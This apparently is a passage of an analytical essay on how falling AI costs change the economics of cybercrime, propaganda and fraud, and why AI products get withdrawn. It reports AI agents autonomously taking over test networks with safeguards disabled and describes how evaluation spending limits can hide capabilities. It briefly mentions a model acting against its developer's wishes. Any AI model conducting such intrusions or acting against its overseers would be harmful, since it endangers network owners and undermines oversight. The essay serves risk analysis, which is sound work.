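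Customers may punish this behavior by leaving. In the essay's rough simulation, a company that skips human checking earns more per task but soon loses so many clients that a more careful competitor overtakes it. How soon this happens depends on guesses about how quickly clients leave. According to the essay, the pressure is probably weaker where clients buy only once or twice a year, or where a company uses agents for its own internal work. Customers also exert little pressure when the damage falls on other people.

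## What do harmful tasks cost with AI, and when do they pay?

A criminal can put up with many failed attempts, but the successful ones have to bring in enough money to cover the cost of them all. Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley used this fact to explain why most people escape crimes that look easy to commit. Their work is probably the best evidence that unprofitability can restrain criminals as well as businesses, and it also predicts what happens when attacks get cheaper.

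### Why most careless people escape

Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) examines why so few of the roughly two billion people then online had accounts hijacked, even though most ignored security advice. In one survey, 90 percent used the same password for several accounts and 41 percent shared passwords with others. Yet by most estimates, fewer than 5 percent of people online had an account hijacked in a given year. If an account is only as safe as its weakest point, careless people should have been victims repeatedly.

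Attackers can't look for everyone's weakest point, because there are too few attackers. In a later version of the argument, Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014), users would outnumber even two million attackers by 1,000 to one. An attacker who wants to make money therefore goes after many people at once, without knowing which of them are careless or have anything worth stealing. Florêncio and Herley write the profit from attacking N people as

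U = (1 − s) · Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N)

Here pᵢ is the chance that the attack works on person i, and Gᵢ is what the attacker can take from that person. The sum covers all N people the attacker tries, and C(N) is the cost of trying them. s is the chance that a bank or another service stops the theft even though the attack worked. Attackers repeat and copy an attack if U is positive, and abandon it if U is negative.

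One of the paper's examples is a password based on a pet's name. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a criminal needs 15 minutes to find out the name of a stranger's dog, which costs $2.50 in wages. One time in 100, the name lets the criminal into a bank account with $1,000 in it, and the bank stops nine out of ten thefts. The criminal takes in an average of $1 per person (0.01 × 0.1 × $1,000), and so loses $1.50 on each attempt. Trying this on a million people could rob a thousand of them of their savings, but criminals have no financial reason to do it because it would bring in $1 million and cost $2.5 million.

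In this model, careful people protect careless ones. Attackers can't tell them apart in advance, so each careful person they target adds to their costs and brings in nothing. This means a very bad security habit can be fairly safe as long as few people have it. Attackers also compete with each other, and by the time one gets into an account, another may already have emptied it.

The evidence is indirect, since nobody can count the crimes that criminals considered and rejected. But the weaknesses were well known, and conscience is unlikely to stop people who steal from strangers. Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort," which seems right for this kind of crime. The model deliberately leaves out attackers who want revenge or fame, those who target one particular victim, and the patient intruders who often work for governments. Success may be worth much more to them than any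 money they could steal.

### What cheaper attacks would change

Suppose an AI model can find the dog's name for five cents. The criminal in the example now makes 95 cents per person instead of losing $1.50, even though people's passwords are no weaker. The bank could make the crime unprofitable by stopping three quarters of thefts when finding the name cost $2.50 per person, but at five cents it would have to stop 99.5 percent.

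Herley divides attacks into scalable and non-scalable ones. The cost of a scalable attack, such as a mass email, hardly grows with the number of people it reaches. The cost of a non-scalable attack grows in proportion to that number, usually because someone has to do some work for each victim. Most kinds of attack are non-scalable, including those that use personal information about the victim. AI can do much of the work for each victim, so it could make many more kinds of attack scalable.

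AI could also make victims easier to choose by making attacks cheaper. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed to break even. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among worthwhile victims than among other people, and such signs are rare. If an attack costs a hundredth as much, one success in 2,000 is enough. The sign then only has to be about five times more common, so many more signs would be good enough.

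Scale also affects whether attacks on software are profitable. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and working out how to use it. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users costs less to find than one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. If each user is worth 50 cents to the attacker, the smaller program is worth $5,000. Attacking it would lose money if the skilled work cost $20,000, but would be profitable if the attacker could do the job for $500.

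If attacks cost nothing, this protection would disappear and every weakness would matter, as in the traditional view of security. Herley thinks costs can never reach zero, because an attacker still has to maintain equipment and turn stolen access into money.

### Propaganda and fraud

An early attempt to measure such costs dealt with influence operations, in which governments or other groups post political messages under false identities. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) used news reports about Russian propaganda firms to estimate that their writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour. On those estimates, a human-written post cost 44 cents on average, compared with about one cent for the computing needed to generate a post with an AI model.

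Musser assumed that most operations would still want a person to approve each post. Let w be the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person can write in an hour, and α how many times faster that person can review a post than write one. If a share p of the model's posts is usable and each costs I in computing, using the model is cheaper when

(w/(αL) + I) / p < w/L

Because I is so small, this condition is roughly α > 1/p. If a reviewer works five times as fast as a writer, the model saves money even when three quarters of its posts are unusable. Across the values Musser tried, the model began to save money when about 25 percent of its posts were usable. At 75 percent, it saved about two thirds of the cost, or $3 million over ten million posts.

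The reviewer's wages made up nearly all the remaining cost, so cheaper computing would hardly have changed the total. Dropping the reviewer would have cut the cost of ten million posts from about $1.4 million to about $100,000. Models have improved so much since 2023 that more operations can probably do without a reviewer.

Musser also looked at whether an AI company could deter propagandists by closing their accounts. Opening a new account would cost them about $7 in staff time, so the company would have to catch between one post in 100 and one in ten to drive them back to human writers. Monitoring could add roughly $1 million to $3.5 million to the cost of ten million posts. But if the propagandists could switch to an open-weight model that was 90 percent as good, monitoring could add less than $250,000.

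The savings are small by government standards. Musser estimates that accounts linked to Serbia posted about 17 million fake messages on Twitter before the end of 2021, and that accounts linked to Saudi Arabia posted about as many. Even if people wrote them all without AI, 17 million posts would cost about $7.5 million. Cost was evidently not stopping governments from running these campaigns, so cheap text probably matters more for smaller groups. Writing is also only part of the expense, since an operation has to maintain many convincing accounts.

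Fraud is more sensitive to the cost of labor. Herley points out that the Nigerian scam starts with a cheap mass email, but then somebody has to spend hours manipulating each person who replies. An AI model can hold these conversations and do the research for a convincing first message. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues, 54 percent of recipients clicked a link in messages that AI had researched and written on its own. Messages from human experts did equally well, while 12 percent of recipients clicked the link in ordinary spam. The experiment had only 101 volunteers, and clicking a link is a much smaller step than sending money, but the result suggests that attackers can now personalize messages without paying for an expert's time.

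### Breaking into computer networks

*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of research on AI agents, reports that even GPT-4, an older model, could exploit publicly known flaws for a few dollars each, less than a human attacker would cost.

Taking over a whole network is harder because it requires many steps in a row. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that an expert would need 14 hours. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimated the cost at $2,900 to $3,500 per success, compared with $1,750 to $2,625 for a human expert at British rates. The AI figure is a blogger's extrapolation from the cost of an older model, so it could easily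 be off by a large factor, but by this estimate AI was not yet cheaper than the expert.

UK AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route that its builders deliberately left open. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

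The attacks cost little. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Several things made the test easier than a real attack:

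- UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automatic protection software, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders.
- Some security features were off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

The network was also small, with no real users and none of the outside cloud services that most companies rely on. It is hard to say whether these differences made the test easier or harder, since real networks are often full of old, forgotten equipment that can help an intruder. UK AISI notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results.

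There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for what human testers would charge to break into Zero Energy. At Bowley's rates, though, $168 pays for about an hour of an expert's time, and an expert is very unlikely to be able to do the job that quickly.

| Task | Date of estimate | Cost with AI | Cost with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write one social media post | 2023 | About $0.01, or $0.15 with a human reviewer | About $0.44 |
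| Take over a weakly defended test network | April 2026 | $2,900 to $3,500 (rough) | $1,750 to $2,625 (rough) |
| Take over a hardened test network | December 2026 | $168 | Unknown, but probably much more than $168 |

The cost of computing is no longer much of an obstacle for an attacker who can get hold of such a model without its safeguards. Even if alert defenders reduced the success rate to one in 100, the computing for each success would cost only $16,800, and a criminal might hope for a ransom many times larger. The risk of being caught during the 99 failed attempts would be a greater deterrent than the cost of computing.

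AI models do not succeed against every target. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes challenges based on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 17 percent, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

For now, safeguards probably protect companies more than the price does, but open-weight models limit how long that can last. A UK AISI analysis covered in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* found that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber abilities, down from six to ten. They were also much cheaper to run. UK AISI cautioned that this does not show whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

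### How a spending limit can hide a capability

Safety testers usually limit how much computing a model may use on each task. They do this because they have to run many tasks several times on many models, and because a common limit makes the models easier to compare. But a run that reaches the limit counts as a failure, even if the model would have succeeded with more computing.

In February 2026, UK AISI estimated how fast the leading models' cyber abilities were growing. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the estimate used time horizons at 80 percent reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit. The February tests used different tasks, many of which may have needed far fewer tokens, but with the same limit GPT-6.2 Astra would almost certainly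 have scored zero on Zero Energy. At the median run's average price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $6, so a test limited to that amount would have missed an ability that costs $168 to use.

The error can also grow over time. Newer models make better use of long runs, so a test with a fixed limit underestimates them by more. A developer who relied on such a test might release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

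Ideally, testers would base the limit on what an attacker would pay rather than on their own budget. Someone who expects a ransom of $1 million would be willing to spend $10,000 on computing, and an intelligence agency might spend far more. Testing at that level is expensive, especially since testers need many runs to estimate how often a model succeeds.

Evaluators have dealt with this partly by allowing longer runs. UK AISI was already using up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones before it tested Mythos. It now also reports what the runs cost, which lets readers judge who could afford them. METR's chart of GPT-5's results at different spending limits shows whether the model is still improving at the highest limit. If it is, the measured result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

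UK AISI has also released a tool called optstop, which continues a test where the results are still uncertain and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough. It mainly saves money on repeated runs, but testers can spend the savings on longer runs.

### Costs other than computing

Getting into a bank account is often easier than getting the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need "money mules," people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that no one can reverse. A mule can usually be used for only one or two transfers, and Herley argues that the supply of mules, rather than stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft. Hijacked computers brought in little money. Criminals could buy control of a thousand of them for $100 to $180, and a network that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners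 only $2.7 million.

If mules are scarce, cheaper break-ins mostly give thieves more passwords they can't use. Ransomware avoids this problem because the victim pays the criminal directly, usually in cryptocurrency, to get locked files back. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* notes that ransomware earns a lot per victim and that criminals can already get ready-made tools for it. Herley's low estimates of criminal income are therefore a poor guide to attacks on companies, where AI may be more profitable.

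Physical weapons depend even less on the price of computing. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists and its own factory, and by some estimates spent about $30 million on chemical weapons. The attack killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than a gas that deadly could have. The cult's biological weapons program apparently killed nobody. Even if asking an AI model 500 questions cost $50,000, that would be less than 0.2 percent of the $30 million.

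AI could still make such a project more dangerous by doing some of an expert's work, which would raise p, the chance of success, even if c stayed the same. The group could also hide its plans more easily if it recruited fewer specialists. But it would still risk discovery whenever it bought materials or equipment, so controls on those purchases should matter much more than the price of inference.

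### Attacks in late 2026

For several months, cheap AI seemed to affect defense more than crime. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That was still true in early November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

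Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to the agency, attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This made them faster and more thorough, and it lowered their costs. None of the weaknesses they used were new, and the software gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

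This roughly fits Florêncio and Herley's argument. The weaknesses had been there for years, but looking for them had not been worth anyone's time. The NCSC's examples are a forgotten digital key and an unprotected connection between programs, which AI can now find in minutes. The agency did not say how large the rise was, and two or three months is a short period. Victims may also have become better at recognizing AI attacks. These attacks are easy to detect for now, but later software could be stealthier.

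### Defenders' costs

The same falling prices also help defenders. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a contest in August 2025 in which AI systems found and fixed flaws in widely used software at an average cost of about $152 per task. By autumn 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month.

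AI can also find mistakes in how an organization has set up its own systems. UK AISI spent two weeks using several models to search a test version of its research platform. The models found real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users, and the institute fixed them.

But after finding a flaw, defenders still have to install the fix on every affected machine without breaking anything. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that this is why defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. A failed attack may do no harm, but a defender's mistake can shut down the company they are protecting. Automated defenders also often lack the clear sign of success that attackers get. A person therefore has to consider each important change, and cheaper computing does not reduce the cost of that person's time.

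Defenders can make attacks less profitable without making every computer impossible to break into, for example by catching more stolen payments or by keeping backups so that a company can refuse to pay a ransom. According to the NCSC, ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI attacks it has seen. A company that follows good practice also gives a little protection to others, because attackers who can't tell which companies are well protected will waste some of their effort on it. This protection will shrink if AI makes it cheap to check every company for weaknesses before attacking.

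## Do AI companies leave working systems unused because of cost?

Most attackers can only use AI systems that a developer has sold or given away. If developers held back their most capable systems because they were too expensive to run, most attackers would have no access to them, even those who could afford to use them. AI companies have withdrawn or restricted several working systems since 2025, including GPT-4.5, Sora and Claude Mythos Preview. Cost played some part in each decision, but the reason was rarely just that a system cost more than customers would pay.

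The public record is also incomplete. Companies have little reason to announce that they built a system and shelved it, so they may have shelved some because of cost without outsiders knowing.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on February 27, 2025. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025), OpenAI charged developers $75 per million tokens the model read and $150 per million it wrote. Its widely used GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI described the model as "very large and compute-intensive" and warned that it might not keep the model in its API, the interface that lets other companies build on its models.

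Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 for $2 and $8, and announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on July 14. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* says it was removing GPT-4.5 because the new model was as good or better on many important tasks "at much lower cost and latency" (latency is how long the user waits).

GPT-4.1 solved 54.6 percent of a set of software repair problems, compared with 38.0 percent for GPT-4.5. But GPT-4.5 scored higher in OpenAI's own results on difficult science questions (69.5 to 66.3 percent) and on following complicated instructions (54.0 to 49.1 percent). In the forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, one developer called GPT-4.5 "far far better" and offered to pay more for it.

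OpenAI also wanted the computing power for other uses. The launch announcement mentioned the need to balance running current models against building future ones, and Techzine reported that a spokesperson gave the same reason in April. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, pointed out that the o1 reasoning model was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems. In Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), he concluded that pre-training was no longer the best way to use computing power.

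OpenAI fairly clearly stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers because of its running costs, even though the model worked. But the model stayed in ChatGPT for almost another year, until OpenAI removed it on June 26, 2026, according to the company's help pages.

### Sora

OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a new version of the company's video generator, along with a phone app, on September 30, 2025. The app had a million downloads in less than five days. ChatGPT subscribers, who paid $20 or $200 a month, could make a limited number of clips with it. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced it would close Sora. The app shut down in April and the API in September.

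Estimates of Sora's cost differ widely. Kotaku cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sora was losing about $1 million a day and that its daily users had fallen from a peak of 1 million to fewer than 500,000. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day to generate videos. The first figure is a loss and the second is total spending, and they may describe different months, but they are too far apart to give a reliable cost.

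OpenAI's explanation was a shortage of computing power. "It's always about compute," chief executive Sam Altman said in an interview quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company did not have enough computing power even for its top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. He also said that Sora was built very differently from the GPT models, so OpenAI would have had to keep developing two kinds of technology.

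OpenAI had recently announced $110 billion of new investment, so it was not short of money. Over a year, a loss of $1 million a day would have used a third of 1 percent of that investment, and spending $15 million a day would have used about 5 percent.

A shortage of chips can end even a profitable product. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2, and a company can use it to earn $3 making videos or $8 writing software. Videos are profitable, but a company without enough chips for both will stop making them. In the deployment condition, c has not changed, but A, the value of the best alternative, has gone up.

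OpenAI had other reasons to close Sora. Downloads had dropped 45 percent by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). AP (2026) reported alarm about fake videos of real people, and film studios had complained about copyright. OpenAI was also considering selling shares to the public, which made an unprofitable app harder to justify. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the team wanted to train another video model, and that the high cost of training it led OpenAI to give up video generation altogether. Sora 2 Pro, the better version, ranked only 19th among video models by then, and OpenAI might have kept assigning chips to Sora if it had been more popular.

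OpenAI reportedly moved those chips to a new model, code-named Spud, for coding and business products. The closure took away one tool for making fake videos, but the economic filter may not have reduced the overall danger, because a model that is good at programming is probably more useful for breaking into computers than a video generator is.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to selected organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They received it through Project Glasswing, a program meant to help defenders find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction was that the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that a general release would be too dangerous (Fortune, 2026).

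Some observers thought the real reason was a lack of chips. Pouladian (2026), in *The Compute Confession*, wrote that Anthropic had built a model it could not afford to run and was presenting a hardware problem as a safety decision. Some evidence supports this. According to WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, a draft announcement that leaked in March described the model as expensive to run and said Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before a general release.

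Mythos's price was not too high for a public product. According to WaveSpeed's *Mythos Pricing and Access*, the rate for Glasswing members who had used up their free credits was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. OpenAI had charged more for GPT-4.5, which it sold to any developer. A chip shortage is a more plausible obstacle, because many more customers would probably have wanted Mythos.

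Anthropic's next releases help separate the two explanations. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted organizations. *Behold Mythos!* describes them as the same model, except that Fable 5 does not respond to requests about security, biology, chemistry or distillation, and gives worse answers about building advanced AI. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for both, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

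Anthropic restricted Mythos 5, the version with the dangerous abilities, but not Fable 5, even though a token costs about the same to produce with either. This suggests that running costs were not the reason for the restriction. Access to later versions has also remained limited, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 for a time.

A limited supply of computing power may still have delayed the public release in the spring. Anthropic had nine weeks to develop safeguards, make the model cheaper to run and find more chips, and outsiders can't tell which of these took the longest. It also had a commercial reason not to wait, because it had filed to sell shares to the public about a week before the release.

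### Products and capabilities

When a company stops selling a product, the capability is lost only if nobody can do the same task with another system at a price they are willing to pay. The table shows what replaced each of these systems.

| System | What customers lost or never got | Closest substitute | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Access through the API | GPT-4.1, which was 37.5 times cheaper for reading and about 19 times cheaper for writing | 46 days after GPT-4.5's launch |
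| Sora 2 | The whole product | Video models from Google, xAI and others | Already available when Sora closed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | General access | Claude Fable 5, which was 2.5 times cheaper but blocked the most dangerous uses | 63 days after the announcement |

OpenAI normally replaces the models it retires. *Deprecations*, its list of discontinued services, gives a recommended substitute for every model whose retirement the company has announced since the start of 2025, except Sora. After OpenAI retires a model as an ordinary product, some customers can still use it by paying for computers reserved for them.

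Sora is the only one of the three that OpenAI dropped without offering a successor, and it may return. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) summarizes an October report that OpenAI was negotiating with a new company, co-founded by former Sora lead Bill Peebles, that makes AI video tools for filmmakers. The company would adapt the model and sell it as a professional tool or service, and OpenAI would receive shares in return. If the deal goes through, Sora, which failed as a cheap app for millions of people, will survive as a tool for a smaller group who can pay more.

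Altman says OpenAI did something similar when it developed GPT-3. The company ended several projects that were working well, including one in robotics, to concentrate its computing and researchers on language models. Sora's researchers are now working on robotics. So a project that loses its computing can return years later, when the company has different priorities.

Cost has stopped a capability only if nobody else offers it for less and the developer doesn't use it either. OpenAI's expensive o3 run on the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024 comes closer to meeting these conditions than the three withdrawn or restricted products do. But cost only delayed that capability, because about a year later customers could get a similar score for a few dollars per puzzle.

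### Investors who pay part of the bill

The deployment condition assumes that the user pays the full cost. AI customers may pay less because investors cover some of the losses, as the British and French governments did with Concorde. OpenAI's $110 billion came from Amazon ($50 billion), Nvidia ($30 billion) and SoftBank ($30 billion). If Sora lost $1 million a day with 500,000 daily users, investors were paying about $2 a day per user.

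When a developer sells AI below cost, the expense also deters fewer harmful uses. Suppose a task costs a developer $100 in computing, and the developer charges $60 to attract customers. A fraudster who expects to make $80 from the task would pay $60 but not $100. The developer can try to detect the fraud, but it can't easily limit the discount to honest customers.

Investors expect a return and are less committed than the governments that signed the Concorde treaty. OpenAI announced the end of Sora less than six months after launching the app, even though it had plenty of investors' money. Subsidies are therefore more likely to last for coding and business products, which companies expect to become profitable, than for products like a free video app. Amazon and Nvidia have an additional reason to keep investing, because they sell computing power or chips to AI developers and may get some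 of their money back as sales.

### Use inside the company

A model that is too expensive to sell may still be worth using inside the company that made it. The company pays only for the computing, with no profit margin added, and may get more value from the work than any customer would.

Suppose a model can design and run an AI experiment for $500. Most customers might pay no more than $200 for that, so there is no product to sell. But if the experiment saves the developer's own researchers a day of work worth $1,200, the developer should run the model as often as it can. If the experiment also improves the next model, it may be worth far more.

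OpenAI's choices in 2026 fit this pattern. Altman said the company needed to concentrate its computing on "automated researchers" and AI for companies. Some of the computing OpenAI saved by closing a public product may therefore have gone to research the public doesn't see.

A developer may also give the public a weaker version of a model than the one it keeps. Fable 5, for example, gives worse answers about building advanced AI. Anthropic's own researchers presumably work without that limit, and if so, they have an ability that the company chose not to sell to everyone. This restriction has nothing to do with cost. But whether a company withholds an ability because of cost or for another reason, someone who looks only at public products would underestimate what AI can do.

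Restricting a system to internal use keeps it away from most criminals, but it does not protect against theft of the model, misuse by employees, or the model acting against its developer's wishes. Ord's concern about a company secretly spending enormous amounts on inference also applies, because internal use doesn't require customers to accept the price.

A company can hold a model back without keeping it secret. Anthropic published a 244-page description of Mythos Preview without putting the model on general sale, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The description gave governments and software companies some warning, but Anthropic published it voluntarily.

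### Cheaper substitutes

A model's high price limits misuse only if no cheaper model can do the same task. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) compares the leading coding agents of November 2026.

| Agent | Coding score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

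If a typical task is worth $10 to a customer, both Claude models cost too much, but Neon doesn't. Whether cost prevents deployment depends on the price of the cheapest system that is good enough, which may be much lower than the price of the best-known one.

Each model ran in its own company's software, so the comparison reflects differences in the software as well as the models. A similar coding score also does not mean that Neon would be as good at breaking into a network, and Google, like Anthropic, can refuse to help with that.

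Companies also sell cheaper alternatives to their own best models. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026 for complex coding and professional work. It charges $2 per million input tokens for the model, a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra. Developers have good reason to offer cheaper models, because customers who find a model too expensive can go to a rival.

Open-weight models further weaken cost as a barrier because nobody can withdraw them. OpenAI could turn off GPT-4.5 for every developer on the same day. If it had published the weights, customers and criminals could have kept running the model on a few rented machines. Because open models are only months behind the best closed ones, a company that stops selling an expensive model may keep the model's abilities from the public for less than a year, even if no other company sells an equally good closed model.

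### What an investment slump would change

If investors lost interest in AI, companies would probably raise prices, shut down more unprofitable products and train fewer large models. Cost would then regain some of its past influence on which systems get deployed, but how much depends on whether the slump only raises prices once or also slows their later decline.

A task that is 100 times too expensive today would become affordable in 2.9 years if prices fell fivefold each year. If the end of subsidies also doubled the price once, the wait would be 3.3 years. If prices fell only twofold each year, because companies could no longer pay for as much research, it would be 6.6 years without the doubling and 7.6 years with it. Most of the additional delay would come from slower progress rather than the loss of discounts.

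A slump could also make computing cheaper. The chips that companies have already bought would still exist, and their owners would rather rent them out for a little than leave them idle. In the earlier example, a chip rented for $2 an hour and used 10 cents' worth of electricity. If demand collapsed, the owner could cut the rent to $1 and still take in ten times the cost of the electricity. The owner would also have to pay for staff, buildings and repairs, but could ignore the price of the chip because that money is already spent. Lower rents could offset some or all of the price increase from lost subsidies, particularly for people who run open-weight models themselves.

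The trained models would also remain. When a developer goes bankrupt, its creditors can sell the models, and the buyer does not have to recover what the developer spent on training. British Airways was in a similar position when it bought out the government's interest in Concorde for a small fraction of the development cost. A company that paid $50 million for a model that cost $2 billion to train could profit at prices that would have bankrupted the original developer.

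Such a sale would also transfer the weights to a new owner. In the Sora talks, OpenAI and the startup had not decided whether the startup would get the weights, which AI developers usually guard closely. A bankrupt company would be less able to insist on good security, and a buyer might not keep paying for the staff who watch for misuse. A slump could therefore make existing models less safe even while it delayed new ones.

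Higher prices would hardly affect abilities that are already cheap. At ten times the price, GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 attack on UK AISI's test network would still cost only $1,680. Uses with thin profit margins, such as fraud against millions of people, are more sensitive to price, and some would become unprofitable.

A slump would do the most to delay abilities that don't exist yet and would take billions of dollars to develop. Even these would be delayed only if the slump reached every major developer. A government that thought it needed such a system could keep paying for it after private investors had stopped. Companies with large profits from other businesses, such as Google, also depend less on outside investors than OpenAI and Anthropic do.
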